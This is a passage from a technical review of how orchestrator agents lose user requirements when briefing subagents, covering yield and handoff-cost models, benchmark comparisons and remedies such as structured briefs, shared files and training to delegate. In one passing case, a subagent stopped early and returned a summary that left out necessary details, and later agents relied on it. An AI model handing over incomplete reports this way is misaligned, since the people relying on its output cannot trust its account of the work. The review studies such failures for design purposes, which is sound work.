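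| | Independent briefs (ρ = 0) | Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | One copied draft (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one brief omits the rule | 22.6% | 13.8% | 5% |
| All five omit it | Under 0.0001% | 2.5% | 5% |

Copying one draft into every brief makes a complete set of briefs more likely, but it also makes it far more common for a requirement to be missing from all of them. Such an omission may also be harder to notice than a partial one. If one report cites a 2023 article and the other four cite sources from 2025, the orchestrator may notice the difference. If no brief included the date rule, old sources could appear in several reports and look normal.

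### How many findings reach the answer

The model in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, by He, mainly concerns losses in the other direction, from subagents back to the orchestrator. It estimates how many findings, such as retrieved facts or test results, reach the final answer.

The agents form a tree. Findings start at the bottom, each agent condenses what it receives into one summary, and the agent at the top (the root) writes the answer. An agent that receives *b* items carries any one of them forward with probability

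r(b) = C b^(−δ)

Here *C* is the chance when there is only one item, and δ sets how fast that chance falls as more items share the same space.

Suppose a task has *N* findings and the tree has *k* levels of summarising. If the work is evenly split, each agent receives b = N^(1/k) items, and the expected number of findings in the answer is

yield = C^k μ^(k−1) N^(1−δ)

The last symbol, μ, is the probability that a brief leads to work that matches what the agent above wanted. A single agent has k = 1 and needs no brief. An orchestrator with one layer of subagents has k = 2, so each finding depends on one brief.

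The paper's estimates are C = 0.571, μ = 0.939 and δ = 0.34. For a task with 100 findings, they give:

- **Single agent:** it carries each finding forward with probability 0.571 × 100^(−0.34), or 0.119, so about 11.9 findings reach the answer.
- **Ten subagents with ten findings each:** the probability at each level is 0.571 × 10^(−0.34), or 0.261. The subagents report about 26 findings and the orchestrator keeps 6.8 of them. Allowing for off-target briefs leaves 6.4.

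With smaller contexts, each agent's chance of keeping an item more than doubles. But every finding now has to pass through two summaries, and multiplying by 10^(−0.34) twice is the same as multiplying by 100^(−0.34) once, so the benefit cancels out. The extra level also multiplies the number of findings by Cμ, or 0.536. In this model, splitting therefore reduces the number of findings, however large the task is.

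The one exception is when agents can condense a certain number of items almost without loss and only start dropping them beyond that number. In that case, groups of about that size can beat one overloaded agent.

### Weaknesses in the estimates

The value of *C* comes from 550 cases in research traces where a web search returned exactly one result. A result counted as carried forward if the agent's next turn contained its address or the distinctive words of its title. *C* is lower when agents rightly ignore useless pages. A subagent's report should be much more relevant than a search result, because the subagent wrote it to answer a brief.

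The value of δ comes from a different behaviour, whether the agent ever used a page during the whole run. In the turn right after a search, agents mentioned about a third of the results whether there were five or 41. For batches of ten, the measured share was 0.354, well above the formula's 0.261. With 0.354 at both levels, the ten-subagent system would deliver 11.8 findings, almost the same as the single agent's 11.9. The claim that a second level loses nearly half the findings therefore depends heavily on how one combines the two measurements.

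The estimate of μ uses MAST's misalignment category, which is too broad. MAST also labels whole runs, so the rate per brief has to be estimated by comparing runs with few handoffs to runs with many. Only one framework, Magentic-One, showed a clear relationship between the number of handoffs and misalignment. The model also assumes that an off-target brief produces nothing useful, even though a subagent that wasn't told which currency to use still returns useful prices. Partly for this reason, He considers 0.939 a lower bound.

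None of the three numbers measures how often requirements get lost. The formula counts all findings equally, and a bus report can have 12 findings instead of six and still break the ban on contacting operators.

### What an extra level buys

The paper grants two benefits to depth. One is protection of the root's context, which lasts for the whole task. An error that enters it stays there, while an error in a subagent's context disappears with the subagent unless it gets into the report. If each item that reaches the root has probability ε of being wrong, the root stays free of errors with probability

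(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

With ε at 2%, a single agent that takes in 100 findings has a 13% chance of staying free of errors, and an orchestrator that takes in ten reports has an 82% chance. Multiplying by the yields gives scores of 1.6 for the single agent and 5.2 for the orchestrator, so two levels are now better than one. A third level would reduce the score to 3.1. The best number of levels grows very slowly with the number of findings, reaching only three for 10,000 findings.

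This calculation favors subagents because it assumes that a report based on ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding. But it counts any error as total failure, which He concedes is too harsh.

The other benefit of subagents is lower cost. A single agent rereads its growing context at every step, and in 6,567 recorded coding sessions its token use grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39. Subagents keep each context short, so the same budget produces more findings. By the paper's estimates, two levels of agents deliver more than one level for the same money once a task has about 403 findings.

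Coding agents don't seem to delegate for either reason. Only 7.8% of 7,244 sessions started a subagent, usually early, and a fuller context made delegation slightly less likely.

### The handoff tax

Anchan and Sen measure the cost of a handoff and the cost of a long context in the same units. They treat a task as a chain of *L* steps that must all succeed. Each step fails with a probability *p* that can rise with the amount of text in the context, and its loss is

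g = −ln(1 − p)

Adding up these losses is equivalent to multiplying the chances of success.

To see what a handoff costs, they compare two agents on the same stretch of work. One continues with the full history and the other starts from a written note. The note may leave out information, but it also shortens the context, so a direct comparison mixes a harm with a benefit. The handoff tax *h* separates them:

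h = loss from the note − loss from the full history + the part of the history's loss due to its length

A tax of 0.05 multiplies the chance of success by about 0.95. The brief at the start of this section carries all eight requirements 66% of the time, so its tax would be 0.41 if losing any of them counted as failure.

The corresponding cost of not splitting is the attention tax. At step *t*, this is the single agent's loss minus the loss of a fresh agent with a short context, written aₜ. With a new agent for every step, splitting helps when

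a₂ + a₃ + … + a_L > (L − 1)h

If context length doesn't affect accuracy, splitting a task can't outperform using one agent. If the attention tax eventually rises above *h*, splitting does better on every task beyond a certain length. Giving each agent several steps spreads the loss from one handoff over those steps, so splitting can do better even if the attention tax at every step is below *h*.

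In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, and the loss per step rises by 0.000005 per token, or 0.002 per transaction. Each note is 300 tokens long, and the tax *h* is 0.02. With these values, using a new agent for every transaction works better than using a single agent from 22 transactions onwards. For a long ledger, the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/0.002), or 4.5. If *h* were 0.41, it would be about 20. Unreliable briefs are therefore a reason to use fewer, larger subtasks.

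### Measuring the tax on a ledger

Anchan and Sen tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by an ID, so the amount had to come from the context or from a note. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000.

To measure the handoff tax, the experiment had the model process 12 transactions and then do the next five twice, once with the full history and once from a note. The estimated tax was 0.077 for notes averaging 137 tokens, 0.036 for 183 tokens and 0.015 for 255 tokens. Longer notes seem to lose less, but the 95% interval for the middle estimate runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the experiment didn't establish that there was any tax.

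They then used these measurements to predict how often each system would process a whole ledger correctly, leaving out percentage fees, which depend on the running balance. The split system started a new agent every five transactions:

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
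| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The model predicted the right winner each time and was never off by more than nine percentage points. This is better evidence than most theories of multi-agent systems have, although the researchers settled the details of the analysis after finishing the runs. They also didn't test ledgers with fewer than ten transactions, the predicted crossover below which the single agent should win.

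The notes were also unusually good. The researchers told the model to record the balance, every open hold and the last 12 transactions, and no reversal referred to an earlier transaction. An orchestrator rarely knows so exactly what the next agent will need.

A pilot with the same model showed that a requirement can get lost without any handoff. The model solved arithmetic problems after reading up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text, with an instruction at the beginning to end with an answer line in a set format. Wrong answers stayed between 3.5% and 6% at every length. Replies without the answer line rose from none to 25.5% (51 replies) as the text got longer, though 47 of those 51 still gave the correct number. An orchestrator with the full specification somewhere in a long context may therefore fail to apply a rule that a subagent follows when given it in a short brief.

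### Information in a brief and in its source

If an orchestrator writes a brief using only its context, the brief can't contain more information about the task than that context does. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, to make this precise. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *X* the full context and *M* a message written from it. Then

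I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; M)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reason is simple. An agent with the full context could always write the message itself, ignore everything else and continue from there. The best possible agent with *X* therefore does at least as well as the best possible agent with *M*.

Real models aren't the best possible agents, since they may overlook or misread parts of a long context. In effect, a model works from a degraded version, X̃. The theorem guarantees that *X* is at least as informative as *M*, but not that X̃ is. In the bus example, a short brief that lists the seven requirements could be more useful to a subagent than a copy of a long conversation in which the user mentioned them in passing.

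The argument also doesn't cover information that a subagent finds for itself. *PACE* (2026) limits the bound to cases with a fixed budget of reasoning tokens and no decline in performance over long contexts, and lists parallel external tools as one way multi-agent systems can avoid it. But access to new information doesn't guarantee a gain. The subagents in *Lost in Delegation* could search the web, and delegation still often reduced accuracy.

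Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts, without tools. They gave every system the same limit on thinking tokens. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the results were:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Subtasks in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% |

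The single agent did best except at the lowest limit, where the models hardly reasoned. The researchers also examined 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly as a single agent but not as a sequence of agents. In 23 of them, the sequence had found the right answer but left it out of the final reply.

One experiment tested the exception for degraded contexts by damaging the text that Qwen3-30B received. With 30% of the tokens replaced at random, the single agent still did better. With 70% replaced, the sequence of agents was clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but never reversed it. Splitting the work can evidently compensate for a badly degraded context, but few real conversations are as degraded as the 70% case.

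### Orchestrators on six benchmarks

If handoffs only lost information, orchestration would never help at an equal budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several multi-agent designs, using nine models and six benchmarks. For the design with an orchestrator and subagents, the average success rates were:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator | Relative change |
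|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | About 32% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The Finance Agent result rules out a model in which handoffs only hurt performance. In those tasks, one subagent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings, so they collect evidence the orchestrator never had. Extra computation may also explain some of the gain. Kim and colleagues gave both designs the same maximum budget, but the orchestrated systems took almost four times as many turns and had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens.

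The PlanCraft result doesn't measure information loss either. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted a wall in three turns. The orchestrated system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and a perfect brief wouldn't have fixed this bad division of work.

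According to one measurement, splitting work among agents does not always increase context loss. Kim and colleagues counted "context omission", in which an agent fails to use an established fact that its current step requires. The rate was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 8.3% with an orchestrator, and 24.1% for subagents whose outputs a program simply joined together. The researchers credit the orchestrator's lower rate to its synthesis of the results. The category covers facts in general, so the rate for users' requirements could be different.

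The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. It suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The table only partly fits this rule, because results got worse on Terminal-Bench, at 34.4%, as well as on the three benchmarks above 45%. In cross-validation, the model explained 37% of the variation in success, though it picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations. It is therefore more useful for choosing a design than for estimating how much a handoff reduces success.

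### The same tasks with eight models

The cost also depends on which model does the delegating. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, ran eight models on 166 office and research tasks, once as single agents and once with the option of delegating to specialised subagents:

| Model | Tasks gained with delegation available | Tasks lost | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
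| Kimi K3 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 16 | 9 | +4.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 26 | 20 | +3.6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 7 | 5 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11 | 11 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |

Gains and losses nearly cancel, with 130 tasks gained and 124 lost. No single value of μ or *h* could describe all eight models.

These changes don't measure the effect of handoffs alone, because the models often didn't delegate. Ding and colleagues classified 625 of the 1,328 comparisons as favourable to the delegating setup and 703 as unfavourable, counting cost and speed as well as success. In 559 comparisons, the main agent did all the work itself. MiniMax M3 gained 24 of its 26 extra tasks without delegating, so its improvement provides almost no evidence about handoffs.

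Where models did delegate, the cases fit both sides of Anchan and Sen's trade-off. In 148 cases, subagents kept bulky material out of the main agent's context, which made a successful run cheaper or faster. But more than half of the 124 lost tasks involved a bad or unchecked result that later steps relied on. In one such task, GPT-5.6 Sol's data subagent stopped after a few steps and returned a summary that left out necessary details. The subagents that built the spreadsheet and the email relied on it, and the system failed a task that the same model had solved alone in about half as many steps.

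GPT-5.6 Sol also started subagents on 93.5% of the tasks that the researchers thought didn't need any. To test how much good planning would help, they gave DeepSeek V4 Flash a correct plan for each task, which specified when to delegate, to whom and for what. On tasks where it delegated, it succeeded about as often as a single agent. Its successful runs took about 13% fewer sequential steps but cost about 3.2 times as much. The orchestrator still had to write the briefs and the subagents had to condense their results, so good planning alone doesn't remove the cost of a handoff.

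## Ways to carry requirements across the handoff

Developers can try to prevent handoff losses by changing what the orchestrator must write, what the subagent receives directly rather than through the orchestrator, or how the model is trained to delegate. Researchers have seldom tested these remedies separately, and most tests count correct answers rather than lost requirements.

### Required fields in the brief

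The cheapest remedy is a list of things that every brief must contain. Besides the checklist for delegation described earlier, Soldani proposes four elements for any instruction to an agent: outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, a study of web research agents, concentrate on the context. Their orchestrator has to write each brief as if to a new colleague, and to include:

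- the subtask
- why it matters to the overall question
- what the orchestrator has established so far
- what is still uncertain
- which directions it has already tried or ruled out

They found that subagents with only a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the orchestrator had already confirmed. Their list covers the state of the research but has no entry for the user's rules, which belong under Soldani's boundaries and evidence. With both lists combined, the one-line Kraków brief from the bus report could become:

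> **Outcome:** Describe Kraków's latest purchases of electric buses, including the price per bus. Write at most 340 words. **Context:** The user will compare Kraków with Hamburg, Lyon, Gothenburg and Zurich. "Electric bus" means a battery bus, so leave out trolleybuses (my choice, not the user's). A trade magazine gave a price in 2023, which is too old to use. We don't yet know whether the city has ordered more since. **Boundaries:** Use official sources only, from 2025 or later. Do not contact the bus operators. **Evidence:** Give prices in euros, with the original amount in złoty and the exchange rate on the contract date (also my choice). Write "estimate" beside any figure that the source doesn't state, and show the calculation. Link every figure to its source. List anything you couldn't confirm and any instruction you couldn't follow.

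This brief covers all seven requirements. It also marks two decisions as the orchestrator's own, so the subagent can object if the official figures don't fit them.

Five briefs of this length total well under 1,000 words, very little compared with the web pages the subagents will read. The bigger drawback is that the orchestrator has to settle the definition and the exchange rate before it knows much about the sources. It can also still leave out a rule or soften it when filling in the fields.

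Lan and colleagues tested their instructions with DeepSeek V3.2 on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. The model scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a delegation tool and only a description of the tool's parameters, and 57.7% with the full instructions.

The test can't show how much the better briefs contributed to the improvement, because the full instructions also encouraged the model to delegate more, kept the main decisions with the orchestrator and made subagents cite their sources. BrowseComp questions also have short factual answers, so an answer could count as correct even if the brief omitted a rule about how to do the work. The closest direct evidence is the experiment by Sun and colleagues in which restoring all the missing fields to damaged notes stopped the forbidden actions.

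### The user's own words

A system can also copy the user's request into every brief. If the software does the copying, the orchestrator can't forget a requirement, weaken it or replace it with a guess. AOrchestra includes the original question in each subagent's prompt. A request as short as the one for the bus report adds little text to each brief.

A subagent that gets a copy of the whole request still needs a brief. A Kraków subagent, for example, needs to know that it has only one city and 340 words, and it needs a definition of a bus, which the request doesn't give. With both texts, the subagent can notice when they conflict. The orchestrator should say which one takes priority, since otherwise the subagent may try to write the entire report.

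Copying requirements is harder when the user has spread them over a long conversation, especially if compaction has shortened it. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) describes a system called Lossless Context Management that stores every message word for word in a database. When the software summarises older messages, it attaches identifiers that point to the originals. Subagents can use these to open the full text, while the main agent sees only the summaries, which keeps its context short.

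The originals therefore survive, but Ehrlich and Blackman acknowledge that they can't guarantee an agent will look for them. If the summary omits the ban on contacting operators, the orchestrator has no particular reason to suspect one exists. Keeping the user's requirements in a separate list that the software never summarises would probably be safer.

### Files that every subagent reads

Requirements can reach subagents without going through the orchestrator's brief. A shared file suits rules that apply to many tasks. In Claude Code, most subagents receive the CLAUDE.md files. For runs without a live user, Anthropic also offers an option that adds a developer's text to the system prompt of every subagent except forks, including subagents started by other subagents.

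Other instructions don't reach subagents as easily. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) describes starting Claude Code with coding and design skills and assuming that its subagents would follow them too. They didn't, because a skill active in the main conversation doesn't automatically become active in a subagent. Garg considered having the orchestrator list its planned subagents and wait for approval, but expected to end up approving the lists without reading them. Instead, the orchestrator now names the relevant skills in each brief and gives the location of the skill file.

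Passing a file's location takes up less space than passing its full text, but the subagent has to open the file. Text that the software loads automatically is more dependable, but every subagent has to read all of it. Garg keeps CLAUDE.md short because each extra line takes up space in every later session. A separate requirements file would be better for a rule that applies to only one task, such as the ban on contacting bus operators.

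The evidence for shared files is indirect, because there was no handoff in the AppSci-Bench builds where an agent read the interface from a file. A subagent can also ignore a file it has read. Soldani calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control. Claude Code's permission rules also apply to subagents, so a developer can block certain commands whatever the brief contains. This is a simple version of the constraint checks that Li, Ma and colleagues proposed.

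### A database for a thousand agents

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic combined exact shared requirements with a shared record of the work. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, proved Fermat's Last Theorem again in Lean. Unlike the team behind the proof Anthropic published in September, they had neither the Prove2Me platform nor a researcher directing them.

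The agents started with a list containing the theorem and 59 milestones to prove, each with a one-line informal description. They also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and kept the proofs in a shared Git repository.

Anthropic told the lead to split up and assign the work, and told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The helpers didn't depend on the lead's briefs for the exact wording of the 60 statements. A grader checked each proof an agent submitted.

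The team finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. This shows that a large team can work with general tools and very little prescribed structure. It doesn't show how much the database helped, because several things had changed since the first proof, including the model and the head start from the 47 lemmas. A requirement like "Use official sources only" is also much less precise than a statement in Lean, so sharing it word for word would leave more room for different interpretations.

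### Forks and full histories

A forked subagent starts with everything in the orchestrator's context, so it can lose a requirement in the handoff only by overlooking or misreading it. That context includes the user's corrections to earlier drafts, which may reveal a preference that nobody stated.

But forks can't restore anything that compaction removed before they started. Forks that run at the same time can still make conflicting choices, as Yan of Cognition warned about parallel agents with shared context.

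The main drawback of forking is the amount of text the subagents reread. Suppose the conversation about the bus report has reached 40,000 tokens and each of five subagents takes 30 steps. Each fork rereads the conversation at every step, or 1.2 million tokens per fork and 6 million for all five. Five fresh subagents with 500-token briefs would reread only 75,000 tokens of instructions. Caching makes the rereading much cheaper, but it doesn't shorten the context, so the relevant requirements are still surrounded by 40,000 tokens of other text.

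*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares giving the next agent the full history with giving it a file it can consult. In the experiments, one model starts a programming or command-line task and another takes over partway through, with all the files the first has produced. In one version, the second model's context contains the whole earlier conversation. In the other, it starts a new session with the original task, the location of a log and an explanation of the log's format. The log records every response, command and output, and the instructions advise the model to begin with the latest entries.

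They tested both versions on two benchmarks, with handoffs 30% and 75% of the way through the first model's usual run. The weaker model was always Qwen3.8-27B, and the stronger one was GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Averaged over the 12 comparisons in each direction, the success rates were:

| Who takes over | Full history in context | Log file |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model from a weaker one | 65% | 72% |
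| A weaker model from a stronger one | 72% | 69% |

When the stronger model took over, the log file gave better results in 10 of the 12 comparisons and worse results in one. It also reduced the average cost per task from $3.94 to $2.47. Li and colleagues suggest that a full history can carry the first model's bad assumptions into the second model's work. A stronger model may do better if it reads only what it needs.

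When the stronger model handed off to the weaker one, the full history was better in eight comparisons and the log in three. The weaker model seems to benefit from seeing how the stronger one reasoned. The three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so its history may have been less useful. Both methods cost the same because the researchers counted the local Qwen model as free.

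These experiments test how to pass on a task's history, not how requirements get lost, because the second model always had the original task and took over all the remaining work. An orchestrator's forks also run on the orchestrator's own model, so neither row applies directly. Still, the results make the middle option look attractive. A subagent could receive the requirements word for word, a brief for its own part, and a log of the orchestrator's work to search if something is unclear.

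### Plans with a fixed structure

A fixed structure for the handoff document makes some omissions easier to find. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that uses such a structure for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how an object responds to forces or heat by dividing it into small pieces.

Three agents work in sequence. The first turns the user's request into a problem specification, using a checklist to find missing information and asking an engineer for it. If a user asks only for a model of a cube under compression, this agent asks about the size, material and load, among other things. The second agent turns the specification into a plan, which the engineer must approve. The third builds the simulation one step at a time.

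Each step in the plan is a short contract with three parts:

- **Objective:** what the step should achieve.
- **Approach:** the operations to perform and the values to use.
- **Verification:** how to check the result.

The agent that builds the model works from the plan alone, and the software doesn't give it the problem specification again, so each step has to contain everything the agent needs. The agent starts a new context whenever it moves between writing, checking and repairing a step. Each new context contains the current step's plan, a list of what the model contains so far, and standing instructions. Each context started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000, even in a run of 1,144 model calls.

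Lei and colleagues ran six problems three times each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 16 of the 18 results were within 10% of the published answer. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the engineer without seeing the published answers. It reviewed the work 134 times, about seven times per run, and requested 27 corrections, all of which concerned the engineering intent, such as the direction of a load. This much review would be a lot of work for a person, and the results reflect the reviewer's help as well as the structure of the plan. Lei and colleagues also did not compare their system with one that used free-form notes.

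The errors are more informative than the success rate. Eight faults passed the checks on their own step and entered the model:

| Source of the fault | Faults | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| The plan lacked a detail that a later step needed | 2 | 2 |
| The agent didn't carry out the plan correctly | 4 | 4 |
| Two steps were sound separately but conflicted | 2 | 1 |

The failed repair involved steps that used different units. The agent discovered the mismatch only when it extracted the results. By then the model was nearly finished, and the agent's attempt to fix it did so much damage that the run ended without an answer. This happened even though the first agent's job includes converting mixed units to a single system. Completing a form for each subtask doesn't ensure that the subtasks agree with each other. The bus report could fail similarly if every city's section passed its own check but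 one gave prices with tax and another without.

Software can also enforce a structure on what subagents return. In Ehrlich and Blackman's system, the orchestrator can apply one prompt to every item in a list and specify the fields each result must have. If a result doesn't match the required format, the software sends the error back to the agent and asks for a correction, up to a set number of times.

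For the bus report, the format for each city's result could require a price in euros, the date of the source and a yes-or-no field for whether the price is an estimate. The subagent would then have to state whether each price is an estimate. It could still answer wrongly, and a program that checks only the format wouldn't detect the error.

### Stating what is handed over and kept

Lossless Context Management also has a rule for subagents that try to start their own subagents. The call must state the work being handed over (the "delegated scope") and the work the caller will still do itself (the "retained work"). If the caller can't name any retained work, the software rejects the call and instructs the caller to do the work directly.

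For example, the Zurich subagent could delegate a search of the city's procurement records and keep the decision about which vehicles count as buses. It could not pass its whole task to another subagent. Ehrlich and Blackman designed the rule to prevent subagents from passing a task along endlessly, rather than to preserve requirements. They report no runaway delegation in their evaluation.

The rule also exempts the first agent, agents that only explore and can't delegate, and any agent that splits its work into independent parallel tasks. The orchestrator's original split of the bus report into five cities would therefore pass without a declaration, even though that is where the rule is most needed.

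A stricter version might help with lost requirements. Before starting any subagents, the orchestrator would have to record where each of the user's seven requirements goes:

| Requirement | In the briefs | Kept by the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Sources from 2025 or later | All five | Check the citations |
| Official sources only | All five | Check the citations |
| Prices in euros | All five, with an exchange-rate rule | Check the conversions |
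| Estimates marked | All five | Keep the labels in the merge |
| One definition of "bus" | All five | Choose the definition |
| 2,000 words | 340 words each | Write the rest and check the total |
| No contact with operators | All five | Avoid contacting them itself |

Software could block the subagents from starting while any row is empty, so the orchestrator would notice an omission before the work began. The check would add one step and a few hundred tokens. This version is speculative, and it still depends on the orchestrator listing the requirements correctly. The software could also confirm only that a cell contains text, not that the brief includes the rule.

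### Training models to delegate

Models differ in how reliably they follow instructions to delegate. When Lan and colleagues gave their delegation instructions to Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter research model, it never used a subagent. Li and colleagues asked stronger models to hand over to Qwen once a task was far enough along. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 113 tasks, GLM-5.3 in six and Kimi K3 in none.

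Lan and colleagues therefore trained the Tongyi model on examples. To collect the examples, they had research agents answer questions with the full delegation instructions and recorded everything the agents wrote. They kept an orchestrator's run only if its final answer was correct, and a subagent's run only if the orchestrator it worked for had answered correctly. They also removed runs with faults such as repeated identical tool calls or citations to sources that don't exist.

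Some of the examples came from a strong orchestrator with weaker subagents. The researchers kept only the orchestrator's side of these runs, because unreliable reports force an orchestrator to split the task more carefully and check the results more strictly.

The model then learned to predict the recorded text, one token at a time, by minimising

L = −Σ log p(token | all the text before it)

The sum includes only tokens that the agent wrote. It leaves out search results and, for the orchestrator, the subagents' reports. It includes the orchestrator's briefs, so the model learns directly from them.

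This is supervised fine-tuning, and it has no reward for a good brief. An example stays in the training set if the final answer was correct and is removed if it wasn't. The set can therefore keep a brief that omitted a rule, because the answer was right anyway, and lose an excellent brief because the search failed for another reason.

The trained model, SearchSwarm, did much better than the model it started from:

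| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4% | 68.1% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 70.9% | 82.5% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| BrowseComp, 200 questions, no subagents allowed | 43.5% | 52.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH, no subagents allowed | 46.5% | 53.3% |

The model also improved when it couldn't delegate (last two rows), so some of the improvement came from better research in general. Most of the gain on these two benchmarks depended on subagents, but subagents also let the model read far more text than fits in one context. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, which is the same size but manages its context differently, scored 67.9% on BrowseComp. SearchSwarm's score is therefore good evidence that a small model can learn to delegate, but only weak evidence that its briefs preserve requirements.

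Kimi's Agent Swarm uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. According to Lan and colleagues, the training changes only the main agent, which learns to distribute tasks, and leaves the subagents frozen. Any improvement therefore has to come from how the main agent splits the work, writes the briefs or uses the results. Kimi K2.5, the model with this feature, scored 78.4% on BrowseComp. That score doesn't show how much the training helped, because K2.5 has other strengths and is more than 30 times the size of SearchSwarm.

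Either method can teach a model to preserve requirements only if the score depends on meeting them. In the bus report, that would mean checking the finished text against all seven requirements and searching the subagents' logs for any contact with operators. Training on questions with short answers does little to teach a model to pass on a rule about what not to do.

### When every agent receives everything

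One way to avoid omissions is to send every message to every agent, but each agent then has to read everything, which loses the short contexts that are a main reason for using subagents. Several earlier systems for engineering simulation worked this way. Lei and colleagues describe them as group chats, in which agents with different roles share one growing conversation.

The amount of text grows quickly with the number of agents. If *n* agents each write *m* tokens and everyone receives all of it, each context grows by *nm* tokens, and the agents together have to read

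n × nm = n²m

If five agents each write 2,000 tokens and every agent reads all of it, each context grows by a manageable 10,000 tokens. With 1,000 agents, each context would grow by 2 million tokens, and the team would have to read 2 billion in total. Agents in Anthropic's team of 1,000 could instead query a database for the tasks and notes they needed.

Sharing everything can itself cause requirements to be lost. Lei and colleagues cite a finite element system in which repeated trial and error filled the context until the model lost track of its constraints and sometimes changed the simulation's parameters arbitrarily. The constraints were presumably still in the conversation when this happened.

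The orchestrator can also receive too much text back. Garg had four subagents working on a codebase when the orchestrator suggested checking on them. The tool it used returned one subagent's raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, and a second status check did the same. The text stayed in the orchestrator's context for the rest of the session. When Garg asked the orchestrator to assess its own work, it attributed more of the cost to these checks than to the subagents' duplicated work. Garg had no token counts to confirm this and treats it as a hypothesis.

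In the same session, two of the four subagents worked on different files in the same part of the program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions first. Garg now recommends giving tasks that need the same understanding to one agent, a principle the essay calls "cognitive locality". This may be a better way to reduce the need for sharing, and with fewer subagents, the orchestrator also writes fewer briefs that could omit a shared rule. The advice comes from one engineer's experience in a few sessions, but it fits the evidence that splitting tightly connected work is risky.

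Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to consider moving some subagents' work back into the main agent. In comparisons across several companies' systems, a single agent that loaded skills as needed often produced better results than subagents did, and often at lower cost and with less delay. One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service and found it hard to keep their style consistent. Style requirements apply across all the subagents' work, and a single agent can follow them without a handoff.

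These comparisons come from systems that Anthropic chose because they benefited from the change, so they don't show how often it would help. The company still recommends subagents when a long context measurably harms the main agent's performance, when parallel tasks need fresh, disposable contexts, or when one agent struggles with too many tools or conflicting instructions. The five city searches in the bus report fit the second case, but choosing a definition of "bus" doesn't, so the orchestrator should do that itself before it starts the searches.
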